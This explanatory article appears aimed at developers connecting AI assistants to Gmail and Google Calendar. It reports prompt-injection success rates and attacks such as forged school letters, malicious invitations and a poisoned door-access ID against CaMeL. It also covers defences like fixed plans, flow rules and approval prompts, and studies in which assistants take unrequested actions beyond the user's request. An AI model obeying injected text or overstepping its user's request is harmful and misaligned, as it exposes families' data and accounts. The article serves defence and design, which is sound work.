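Two studies from October 2026 compared a wider range of models. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average, though that figure includes some old models. Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4. *I-HITL* (2026) tested ten models with three attacks. Attempts to remove a spending limit and to steal credentials each succeeded at least once against seven of the ten, and an account takeover succeeded against five. No attack worked on the Claude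 models, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models were the most vulnerable. After learning of the spending-limit results, the payments company Circle added a warning to its documentation against giving agents access to email.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection test. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and argues that a reassuring headline obscures this. Both can be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on others. In its own summary, Anthropic places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety.

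These figures are hard to turn into a rate for a particular connector, such as ChatGPT's link to Google Calendar. OpenAI used to publish a test called "Connectors" but dropped it because recent models almost always pass. Live products also add prompts, classifiers and administrators' restrictions that most of these tests leave out. The safest assumption for an integrator is that a current model will ignore nearly all hidden instructions but occasionally follow one.

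### Plans that incoming text can't change

If the model sometimes obeys a stranger, the integrator can arrange the software so that obeying does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that an agent able to do anything can offer reliable safety with current language models. Their six patterns all work by restricting what the agent can do:

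| Pattern | How an email and calendar assistant would work | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed commands and never sees the results | Summaries, and anything else that involves reading an email |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any email | Tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Questions that require comparing the full text of several emails |
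| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads emails but has no tools | A planner that can change course because of what an email says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a short program before any email is read | The same as with a fixed plan, though a program can include loops and conditions |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the model's context once it has served its purpose | Follow-up questions that depend on the removed text |

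For an email and calendar assistant, the paper recommends three of these: a fixed plan, a program and the dual LLM. In one example, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails John. A malicious invitation in the calendar can change the text of that email, but it can't add a third call or change the address, which came from the user.

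A dual LLM goes further by keeping the emails away from the model that plans. The reading model might find an address in an email and store it under a label such as `VAR1`. The planning model can then request a message to `VAR1` without having access to the address, which ordinary code fills in just before the call. Any instruction in the email reaches only a model that has no tools. But the stored value can still be wrong, and the planning model cannot check it.

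Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on CaMeL, a system that combines a fixed plan with two models. A homeowner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had inserted text with a different ID into that message, so CaMeL gave the wrong person access even though it followed its plan exactly.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect these patterns to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's text should rarely decide what the assistant does. That's true of "tell my colleagues I'm on holiday", provided the plan allows for a list of recipients of unknown length. It's less true when the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, another of their examples, because the sender's text has to influence what the assistant looks up. A malicious sender could ask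 for something private, and the assistant could send it while following the plan (read the email, search the mailbox, reply). For a request like that, the user should see the reply before it goes out.

### What the school letter may decide

For the school letter, a fixed plan costs almost nothing, because the parent's request already determines the steps. The backend lists the family calendar's events, creates the new ones and reports the result. A reading model without tools extracts the entries, and code decides where each part of a `create_event` call comes from:

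```
from the letter        title, start, end, place, description
from the parent        calendarId, chosen once from a list
set by code            no attendees, notificationLevel NONE
unavailable            update_event, delete_event, all Gmail tools
```

The letter's text can determine the details of an event, but not the tool, the calendar or the recipients. If it includes an instruction to delete June's events or to email everyone in the parent's contacts, the worst likely outcome is a calendar entry with a strange title. A limit of, say, 60 new events prevents a forged letter from adding thousands.

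The family gives up some convenience. If a genuine letter says "email Mrs Patel by Friday if your child has an allergy", the assistant can't send that email as part of the import, but it can list the instruction for the parent to deal with. If the parent then asks the assistant to send the email, that's a new request with its own plan, and the address should come from the parent or their contacts, not from the letter.

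This design doesn't stop false information. A forged letter could change the pick-up time by an hour or give a false meeting place, and the entry would look normal. For letters that arrive by email, the integrator can accept only messages from an address the parent has confirmed as the school's, after checking that the email system has authenticated the sender. These checks fail if somebody has broken into the school's account.

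If the backend quotes the letter in an event's description, a stranger's words stay in the calendar, where another assistant may read them later. A malicious instruction that did nothing during the import could then reach an assistant with more tools. The backend should therefore quote only the line with the date, limit its length and remove links. It should also treat events it reads from the calendar as untrusted, since some may be invitations from strangers.

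### Rules about where information may flow

A fixed plan suits a known task, but for a general assistant, an integrator can instead set rules that apply to every request, whatever the model has planned. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent does this with mandatory access control, an old idea from operating systems in which individual programs cannot override a central policy.

SEAgent labels each tool according to what it acts on (local data, outside data or physical devices), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive it is. Two more labels describe whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. While the assistant works on a request, SEAgent records which results reached which agent, and before each tool call it compares that path with its policies. The main policy against injection amounts to this:

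```
if    an earlier tool returned unfiltered outside content
and   the next tool writes or executes
and   the next tool has moderate or high sensitivity
then  block the call
```

Another policy blocks sending an email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. The rules don't depend on spotting malicious wording, so clever phrasing doesn't help an attack get past them.

The researchers tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with injected instructions. They compared it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that separates tools from each other. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

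| Task group | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Slack | 84.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Workspace | 26.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second benchmark, InjecAgent. On harmless tasks from a third benchmark, it raised no false alarms for those that needed one or two tools, but it did raise false alarms in 5.13% of those that needed three or more. Checking the policies took a few milliseconds.

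SEAgent's main policy helps explain the zeros. If the labels are right, it blocks every sensitive write that follows outside content, as all injected writes do. But the calendar entries the parent wants also follow outside content, in this case an unfiltered school letter sent by email. If the integrator labels `create_event` as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block all 40 entries. Labeling it as low would let them through, along with any event a stranger wants to add.

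Both false alarms in the test were of this kind. The agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, although anyone can edit it. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how often users ask for tasks that combine reading outside text with writing to an account, and people who connect an assistant to their email and calendar probably do this very often.

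SEAgent supports more precise policies than the four the researchers tested. A rule can depend on a call's arguments, and it can have the system ask the user instead of blocking the call. For this family, once the assistant has read an email, the integrator could allow `create_event` only if the calendar is the family's and the list of attendees is empty, and block every other write. The labels don't change while the system runs, so the rules are easy to audit, but somebody has to label each new tool correctly before the assistant uses it.

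Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed the user's request only when an attacker prompts them to, but OverAct's results contradict this. A flow rule may still catch some overreach that no attacker caused, because it blocks the same path regardless of the cause, but it won't stop an assistant from deleting events if no outside text came first.

### Classifiers that look for malicious text

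Google Workspace Studio, whose flows run unattended, relies partly on a series of classifiers that check each flow for injected instructions, according to *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026). One classifier compares the flow's prompt, fetched content and output to see whether the flow has drifted from its purpose. If the system detects abuse, it halts the flow immediately.

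For the school letter, such a check might flag that a flow meant to create events is about to send an email. It would have less evidence of an attack that only adds a false event, because the flow is supposed to create events. Quinney gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Classifiers make attacks harder because the attacker has to get past them as well as the main model, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that such detection can't guarantee that every attack fails.

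Studio gives each flow separate permissions, which also limits what an attack can reach. In Quinney's example, a compromised flow that sends email can't open Drive, though the attacker could still reach the user's whole mailbox. The school-letter flow has the full `drive` scope, so an attacker who compromised it could also reach Drive. Administrators can set data loss prevention rules that stop Gemini from using Drive files with a chosen label, such as "Financial", but a household has no administrator to do this.

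### When someone steals the tokens

None of these defences helps if somebody steals the parent's token, because the thief can send requests to Google directly. From February, Google's terms require agents to use its MCP servers, but this won't stop a thief, who has no reason to follow those terms.

| Measure | Against hidden instructions | Against a stolen refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Limit what the assistant can do | Limit what the thief can do |
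| A dedicated account with one shared calendar | Keeps the parent's mail and other calendars out of reach | The same |
| No deletion tool | Stops the assistant from deleting events | No effect |
| A fixed plan or flow rule | Blocks most actions the user didn't request | No effect |
| Encrypted token storage | No effect | Helps if the thief copied only the database |
| Revocation | Stops further writes | Stops further use |

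An integrator with many customers is an attractive target because it holds a token for each of them. In August 2025, for example, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, was an AI chat agent for company websites, and customers could connect it to their other business systems.

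Google reported that on 9 August the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Workspace accounts. Only accounts that someone had connected to Drift were at risk, and the attackers couldn't use the tokens to reach other mailboxes in the same organisation. Google revoked the tokens and switched off the integration. The customers hadn't lost a password or clicked on a bad link, so nothing they did that month would have prevented the theft. How much they lost depended on which accounts they had connected earlier and which permissions they had granted.

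### Storing tokens and cutting them off

A stolen access token expires within an hour, but that's long enough to do serious damage. At the Calendar API's standard rate limit, a token with 30 minutes left allows 18,000 requests. The short lifetime mainly stops the thief from coming back the next day, and a thief with a stolen refresh token can still do that by getting new access tokens.

Google exchanges a web application's refresh token for a new access token only if the request includes the client's ID and secret. The integrator should keep the client secret in a different system from the refresh tokens, so that a copy of the token database isn't enough to obtain access tokens. It should also encrypt the refresh tokens and hold the encryption key in a separate service. Attackers who take control of the running backend can still decrypt tokens as the connector does, but they have to stay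 inside the system to do so, and the integrator may notice them there.

Tokens can also leak through logs. A backend that logs whole requests for debugging will record the access token in the header, and anyone who can read the logs can use the token until it expires. Home-made assistants can expose credentials through their configuration files. In Google's setup instructions for its AI application Antigravity, the user puts the client ID and secret in an ordinary configuration file. Anyone who follows them shouldn't keep that file in a shared folder or publish it with the project's code.

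An assistant that stores no refresh token leaves no long-lived credential to steal, but the user has to sign in again about every hour, which Google's guide treats as a problem to fix. For a parent who imports a school letter three times a year, the added security is worth signing in each time. An assistant that adds dates while the parents are at work needs a refresh token, so automatic writes carry more security risk.

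When a user disconnects or stops using the assistant, the integrator should revoke the token with Google before deleting its own copy, because deleting that copy doesn't disable a stolen one. After a breach, the parent should also remove the assistant's access in the Google Account settings without waiting for the integrator. Changing the Google password doesn't reliably replace this step, because it cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes but leaves a token for Calendar alone working.

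An app-specific password for an iCloud account has no hourly expiry, so a stolen one works until the user revokes it or changes the main Apple password, which cancels all the app-specific ones. A parent who has connected both services therefore has to cut off each one separately.

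## Where to require the user's approval

The parent may want to review and approve the 40 dates before the assistant adds them. The integrator decides which writes need this approval, what the parent sees, and which software makes the assistant wait. If waiting depends only on the model, one mistake by the model can cause a bad write and skip the approval that would have caught it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most decisions about approval to integrators. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the call's inputs before sending it. Because these are only recommendations, an assistant that never asks for approval can still comply with the specification.

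### Four places to put the approval

| Where the approval sits | Example | Can the model skip it by mistake? | How else it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A tool description that tells the model to ask first | Yes | A long session pushes the instruction out, or a malicious email overrides it |
| The assistant's application | ChatGPT's approval card | No | The user has saved too broad an approval, or the application treats a risky action as harmless |
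| The connector's server | A form from Google's MCP server | No | The application accepts the form without showing it to anyone |
| The account provider's policy | An administrator's rule on external sharing | No | The rule is wrong, or no rule covers the action |

An email connector listed by Glama, a catalogue of MCP servers, relies on the model to get the user's approval before sending. One function creates a draft and another, `confirm_send_email`, sends it. The second function's description includes the instruction "Never call this function without explicit user confirmation." But the only input the function requires is the draft's ID, which the model already has. The model can therefore send the email without asking the user, or after misinterpreting an earlier remark as approval. Yue's instruction to wait was also only text in the model's context. The integrator could fix this by having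 the application create a one-time code when the user clicks "Send" and making the function require that code.

Approval in the application is stronger because the backend holds the token. The backend can store the proposed call, show it to the parent and attach the token only after the parent approves. But the model still chooses the call's arguments, and if it also writes the approval prompt, it might describe a call that invites Grandma as "adding sports day". Code should therefore build the approval prompt from the arguments.

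### How a server asks for approval

Google's MCP servers ask through form elicitation, a part of MCP that lets a server put a short form in front of the user. If the assistant tries to move sports day on the family calendar, the exchange could go like this:

1. The application sends an `update_event` call with the new times.
2. Google's server makes no change yet. It replies that it needs input, and includes a message and a form.
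3. The application shows the form and names the server that is asking.
4. The parent accepts, declines or closes the form.
5. The application sends the call again with the parent's answer, and the server makes the change only if the parent accepted.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* distinguishes declining from cancelling, which means closing the form without choosing. The write shouldn't run in either case, but after a cancellation the assistant can ask again later, because a parent who shuts the laptop hasn't refused. Because the application sends the call twice, the server should check that the second call has the same arguments as the one the parent approved.

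Google lists sending emails, modifying shared calendar events, updating or trashing files, and accessing shared data as sensitive actions. Applications that can show forms use the server's main address, which ends in `/mcp/v1`. Other applications use a fallback, `/mcp/v1self`, which has only the tools and results that work without forms under Google's default policy. Some calls to the fallback may still need approval, so an integrator can't use it to avoid the forms.

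The server depends on the application to show the form accurately and return the user's actual answer. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option in OpenAI's command-line coding tool that approves every such form without involving the user. The server receives the same "accept" as it would from a person, so that response alone doesn't prove that the user approved anything.

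A provider's policy doesn't have this weakness, because Google refuses any action that a company's administrator has blocked, even if the user approves it. But a policy can't be used to check whether the parent wanted a particular entry.

The application and Google's server also have different information. The server has the current version of the event and the list of people who can see the calendar, but not the school letter, so it can't show the parent which line a date came from. Google advises integrators to keep their own permission rules active, but lets them reduce generic prompts that duplicate its forms. The integrator should keep a prompt that compares each entry with the letter, because it doesn't duplicate those forms.

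### What current products ask

A standing approval is a saved setting that lets later actions of a given kind run without a new prompt. Products differ in who can grant one:

| Product | When it asks | Who can grant standing approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Depends on which of four levels applies | Users of eligible personal accounts, for accounts they connected themselves |
| Claude | Before each action by default. In Auto mode, only if an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval | The user, but on Team and Enterprise plans only if an owner allows it |
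| Google's MCP servers | Before sensitive calls | User and administrator policies determine when a form appears |
| Workspace Studio | Before steps that share data outside the organisation, unless an administrator turns this off | Only an administrator, for now |

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels. "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask before reading as well as writing. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but makes it ask before changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make changes that OpenAI considers low-risk without asking, while riskier ones may lead to a prompt or a refusal. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer this level, so a user has to choose it for an individual app or connected account, where available.

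The parent can't tell from the name "low-risk" whether the school dates will be added without a prompt, because OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include creating or editing a record, which could cover a calendar entry. The level also appears as a button on the approval card. Clicking it approves the current action and allows future low-risk actions on the same account. A parent who wants to approve only sports day can click "Allow once". ChatGPT doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of a managed workspace, for connections that are available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review.

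Anthropic acknowledges that the automated check in Claude's Auto mode can miss risky actions. Users can choose Manual mode to approve every action. Where the option is available, they can instead set a single tool to "Always ask". The parent could then leave Auto mode on for calendar entries and still approve every email.

In Workspace Studio, administrators can set the approval requirement for steps to "Always", "Let user decide" or "Never". Google's *Require approval for flows* explains that "Let user decide", the default for steps that share data externally, currently works the same way as "Always". Google plans to let users allow automatic approval under this setting, so an administrator who wants to keep the current behaviour should switch to "Always" now. Custom steps and steps that use third-party connectors default to "Never" because those features are initially off. An administrator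 who turns the features on should change the approval setting at the same time.

Studio can also base approval on the data involved. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (Google, 2026) announces rules that can block a flow, or make a person review it, depending on where its data came from, which data it used and who could see the output. A school could let a flow email trip reminders to parents without review but require review whenever the flow uses a file on pupils' medical needs. A rule based only on the type of action would treat both emails alike. The data rules are available only in certain paid and education editions.

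Products also gain new actions after users have chosen their settings. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists three choices for workspace administrators: enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. Enabling only new read actions suits most organisations, because someone then has to consider each new kind of write before employees can use it. A Microsoft administrator's consent to the underlying permissions doesn't turn the actions on.

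Many users will probably keep the default. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode. Some of the others need to make changes, but the figure still suggests that an optional safeguard will protect only a minority.

### Which writes need approval

MCP servers can label each tool with four hints: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating it is harmless, and whether it interacts with outside entities. An application might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically and ask the user before running a destructive one. If a hint is missing, the protocol defaults to the riskier value. A server can supply false hints, so applications must not rely on hints from untrusted servers.

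Even accurate hints are too coarse for a calendar. Google marks `create_event` as neither destructive nor open to outside entities, so an application that asks for approval only before destructive or outward-facing calls could send Grandma her 40 invitations without asking. The backend has to check the arguments of each call to distinguish invitations from a private reminder.

One workable method scores every proposed write from 0 to 2 on four questions:

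| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Fully | Partly, or for a limited time | No |
| Whom does it reach? | Only the user | People who can already see the calendar or file | Anyone who gets a message or new access |
| How sensitive is the content? | Routine | Personal, such as a child's whereabouts | Health, money, identity or account security |
| How many items does it affect? | 1–5 | 6–100 | More than 100 |

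The highest of the four scores determines what approval the assistant needs. At 0, the assistant acts and reports afterwards. At 1, the user approves once for the whole batch or grants a standing approval. At 2, the assistant asks every time. Averaging the scores would hide serious risks. For example, an email to the teacher about packed lunches scores 2, 2, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the assistant could send it under a standing approval, even though nobody can take the email back.

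Here is the method applied to ten common actions:

| Action | Undo | Reach | Sensitivity | Number | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a private reminder to buy stamps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Save a draft email about packed lunches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Add sports day to the family calendar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Once, or standing |
| Add the 40 school dates to the family calendar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Once for the batch, or standing |
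| Move a family calendar event that has no guests | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Once, or standing |
| Move one unshared file to the trash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Once, or standing |
| Add sports day and invite Grandma | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Every time |
| Send an email about packed lunches | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Every time |
| Share the lunch money spreadsheet with someone new | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Every time |
| Move 300 emails to the trash | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Every time |

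The scores for undoing a change apply only if the backend has saved the data needed to undo it, such as the old time of a moved event. The cut-offs of 5 and 100 items are judgments, and an integrator whose customers handle hundreds of events a day might raise them.

The backend has to count items across the whole task, because if it scored each call separately, the school letter would count as 40 small writes. It should also fill in Google's defaults for guest emails and the calendar before scoring.

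Sensitivity is the hardest to score because it's difficult to write code that recognizes "Dr Shah, 3pm" as a medical appointment. A model can help, but its output should only be used to raise a score. If it could also lower scores, a mistake or a malicious email might remove a necessary prompt, whereas wrongly marking a routine entry as sensitive just gives the parent an unnecessary one. When the backend can't determine a score, it should use 2.

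The blog post *Threshold based HITL in MCP* (realarcherl; HITL means "human in the loop") proposes a stricter rule of always asking the user before any tool writes, deletes, sends or publishes. This is simpler to build and harder to get wrong, so it suits a new product or one that people use a few times a year. But an assistant that people use every day would have to ask for approval of every draft and private reminder.

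Risk also depends on what else the assistant has done in the session. The Model Context Protocol blog cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can leak data if it follows a stranger's instructions, so once the assistant has read outside text, the backend should treat a score of 1 as a 2 and ignore standing approvals. The fixed plan for importing school letters can be an exception, because the letter can't affect which calendar, recipients or tool the assistant uses.

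A standing approval should be about as specific as the task. "Always allow Google Calendar" covers every calendar and every kind of change. A better approval for this family would be "Add up to 60 events per letter from the school's confirmed address to the Family calendar, with no guests, until 31 July 2027." Google's scopes can't express these limits, but the integrator's backend can enforce them. The expiry date matters because nobody is likely to remember the setting a year later.

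### What the prompt should show

A prompt that asks "Allow Claude to use Google Calendar?" gives the parent almost nothing to check. A usable one needs five things:

- **The account and destination.** A parent with both a work and a home account needs the address, and the calendar's name should appear with the number of people who can see it.
- **The exact change.** The prompt should give the final date, time and place that the backend will send.
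- **The recipients.** It should name everyone who will get an email or new access, or state that nobody will.
- **The source passage.** The parent can then compare the entry with the letter's own words.
- **The difference from existing data.** For an update, the old and new values belong side by side.

When one Google Workspace administrator asks another to approve a sensitive change, the request shows who is affected and the configuration before and after the change (Google, 2024). An assistant asking to change a calendar event can use the same format: "Sports day starts at 10:00 instead of 9:30."

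For the school letter, the parent should get one prompt for the whole batch. Forty separate ones would ask the same question about the same calendar over and over, and would never show that two entries clash. The batch prompt could look like this:

```
ADD 37 EVENTS TO THE FAMILY CALENDAR?

Account    parent@example.com (Google)
Calendar   Family, which 1 other person can see
Emails     None. No guests.
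Changes    New events only. Nothing edited or deleted.
Source     School letter uploaded today, 40 entries

PLEASE CHECK (2)
[x] Thu 4 March 2027, all day: Year 4 museum trip, back by 4
    Letter: "Thursday 03/04/2027, Year 4 museum trip, back by 4"
    Why: 3 April is a Saturday. The letter gives no start time.
[x] Fri 11 June 2027, 9:30-12:00: Sports day, School field
    Letter: "Sports day, Friday 11 June, 9.30 to 12, school field"
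    Why: The letter gives no year.

READY TO ADD (35)
[x] Fri 5 February 2027, all day: Trip forms due
[x] Mon 15 - Fri 19 February 2027, all day: Half-term
    ... 33 more, each with its line from the letter

NOT ADDING (3)
    "Thursday 05/04/2027"       No matching date     [Choose date]
    Staff training, 22 Feb      Calendar already has
                                "School closed"      [Add anyway]
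    Parents' evening, 9 March   Already there        [Show]

[Add 37 events]      [Edit]      [Add none]
```

The prompt lists the entries that involved a guess first, with the reason for each. The parent can untick one bad date without rejecting the other 36, and the button's label describes what clicking it will do. The entry with no matching date is left out until the parent resolves it. These features help only if the parent reads the prompt.

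When the parent approves the list, the backend should save it and run only calls that match it exactly. If the model then changes a date, or the other parent adds a matching event before the backend starts writing, the backend should request approval again for that entry. Unanswered prompts should expire, since the calendar may look quite different after a week.

The assistant's application should show this prompt. MCP forms allow only simple fields, so a form could list the 37 events with tick boxes, but letting the user edit each event's title, date, start, end and place would take 185 separate fields. Servers also shouldn't put clickable links in a form, so the form couldn't link to the original letter.

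Google's server may still request approval itself. If it treats additions to the family calendar as sensitive, the parent could approve the batch and then face 37 forms, because each `create_event` call is separate. The integrator should test for this before launch. The application should not accept the forms automatically, even though the parent has already agreed to the list. MCP defines "accept" as the user's explicit approval of that request, and automatic answers would remove the server's own check on the application.

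### Drafts, separate calendars and delays

Sometimes the assistant can do the work without asking for approval and leave the last step to the user. In Gmail, it writes a draft. The user sees the email in its final form, including the recipients, and can edit it directly before sending it. Google uses the same arrangement for Classroom, its service for schools, where an assistant can draft an announcement for the teacher to review and post.

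Workspace Studio also launched with the ability to draft emails but not send them. In August 2026, Google added steps that affect other people, along with the confirmation settings. Integrators building a new connector could likewise gain experience with drafts before offering sending.

A draft protects the user only if the assistant can't send it on its own, so if the model also has a sending tool, the integrator has to require the user's approval before that tool runs. Google's `create_draft` tool doesn't support attachments yet, so a parent who wants to return a signed trip form has to attach it by hand. The tool also returns only the draft's ID, so the user needs to open the draft in Gmail to check it rather than rely on the assistant's summary in the chat.

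Google Calendar has no drafts, but an unshared calendar can serve as one. The parent creates a calendar called "School 2027" and has the assistant add all 40 dates to it. Nobody else can see them, so the parent can fix any mistakes before sharing the calendar. The parent checks the dates in the normal calendar view, alongside work and family events, where clashes are much easier to spot than in a list. Once the dates look right, the parent shares the calendar with the other parent, who can then see them all at once. Having the assistant write only to an unshared calendar may also avoid Google's forms for shared events.

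This works only once per calendar. After the parent has shared "School 2027", both parents can immediately see any events added from the next letter. The family can create a new calendar for each letter, which soon becomes untidy, or have the assistant copy checked events from a private calendar to the shared one. If the assistant copies them, the backend should duplicate the stored events exactly, because having the model read the letter again could introduce errors that the parent has had no chance to check.

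With delayed sending, the backend holds a message for a set period and sends it unless the user cancels. If the user isn't paying attention, the email still goes out, whereas an unanswered approval prompt or an unsent draft does nothing. A ten-minute delay helps a parent who clicks "Send" and then notices the wrong name, but it's almost useless when an automated task queues a message while the parent is in a meeting.

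Delays therefore work best after an approval, or for routine messages to people the user has already chosen, such as a weekly list of dates for the other parent. The backend should control the timer, notify the user's phone when it starts and provide a cancel button that works without the model. If the provider also requires approval, the integrator should get it before the delay begins. Google's server returns its approval form only when the application makes the call, so if the backend waits until the timer runs out to make it, the form may appear after the user has put the phone away, and the email will stay unsent.

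## Comparing automatic writes with manual review

An integrator can have the parent check all 40 entries, only the doubtful ones, or none. The best choice depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how many of its mistakes the parent would catch, and how much harm a missed mistake would do.

### The case for writing automatically

Automatic writes save the few minutes of checking and avoid the wait for someone to answer an approval prompt. With manual review, an event from a letter emailed at 11:00 may not reach the calendar until the evening, and if both parents overlook the prompt, sports day is never added. For a family that relies on the calendar, a missing event can do as much harm as a wrong one.

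People also make mistakes when they copy data by hand. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with three small language models at copying 49 ultrasound reports into a form with 185 fields. The research assistant got 98.4% of fields right. Most of the errors were data-entry slips, such as failing to split a measurement across three boxes. A parent who typed five fields per entry at that accuracy would get something wrong in about three of the 40 entries. A school letter is easier to copy than a medical report, so the real figure is probably lower, though not zero. The best of the three models ran on a single personal computer and got only 86% of all fields right, but 97.3% of dates.

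Frequent prompts can also make people worse at noticing the ones that matter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention. The prompts then catch very little but still cause delays, and everyone involved may believe that a person is checking.

### The case for review

The parent knows things that aren't in the letter. The school may have cancelled the museum trip by text message yesterday, or the parents may have decided that their child isn't going. The model could copy that line perfectly, pass all the backend's checks, and still add an unwanted entry that only somebody who knows the family can catch.

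Review also leaves the decision with the person affected by the result. If the date is wrong, the parent takes a morning off work and finds an empty school field. A parent can reasonably want the final say over the family calendar even if the software makes slightly fewer mistakes.

People may also review better when they know the subject and care about the outcome. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Nine of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found this bias and four did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets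 at the US military academy West Point. A parent checking their own child's dates is more like the experts than the online workers.

### How people answer approval prompts

Much of the published data on approvals concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

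A high approval rate doesn't prove reviewers are careless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out whether reviewers are checking, a test has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic tested manual approval with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check in Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

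Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the study when it made the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. And a shell command is harder to judge than a date. A parent would probably catch far more than 13.6% of wrong calendar entries. The decline over a session is more worrying, since there's no obvious reason it would affect only programmers.

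Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who connect a Google account will therefore start with Auto mode's automated check instead of a prompt before each action. The announcement's figures all come from coding, so they don't show how well the check recognises an unwanted calendar entry.

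Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested more familiar actions. In this study, 113 US adults who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants used one of three systems:

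| System | Prompts per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

People who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each and let through 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is harmless and perhaps useful, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

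In the second system, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user for review, but participants still approved 46% of them. Integrators can't assume that people will catch an error just because the software shows it to them.

The third group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came to them for approval under these rules. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to be reliable once Yan included the time spent setting up the rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a design protects them.

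Many users eventually switch the prompts off. Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's research, reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. These users may still be supervising the agent, since experienced users also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But this kind of supervision depends on watching the screen, as a programmer does, so it doesn't help a parent who is at work and doesn't know an import is running.

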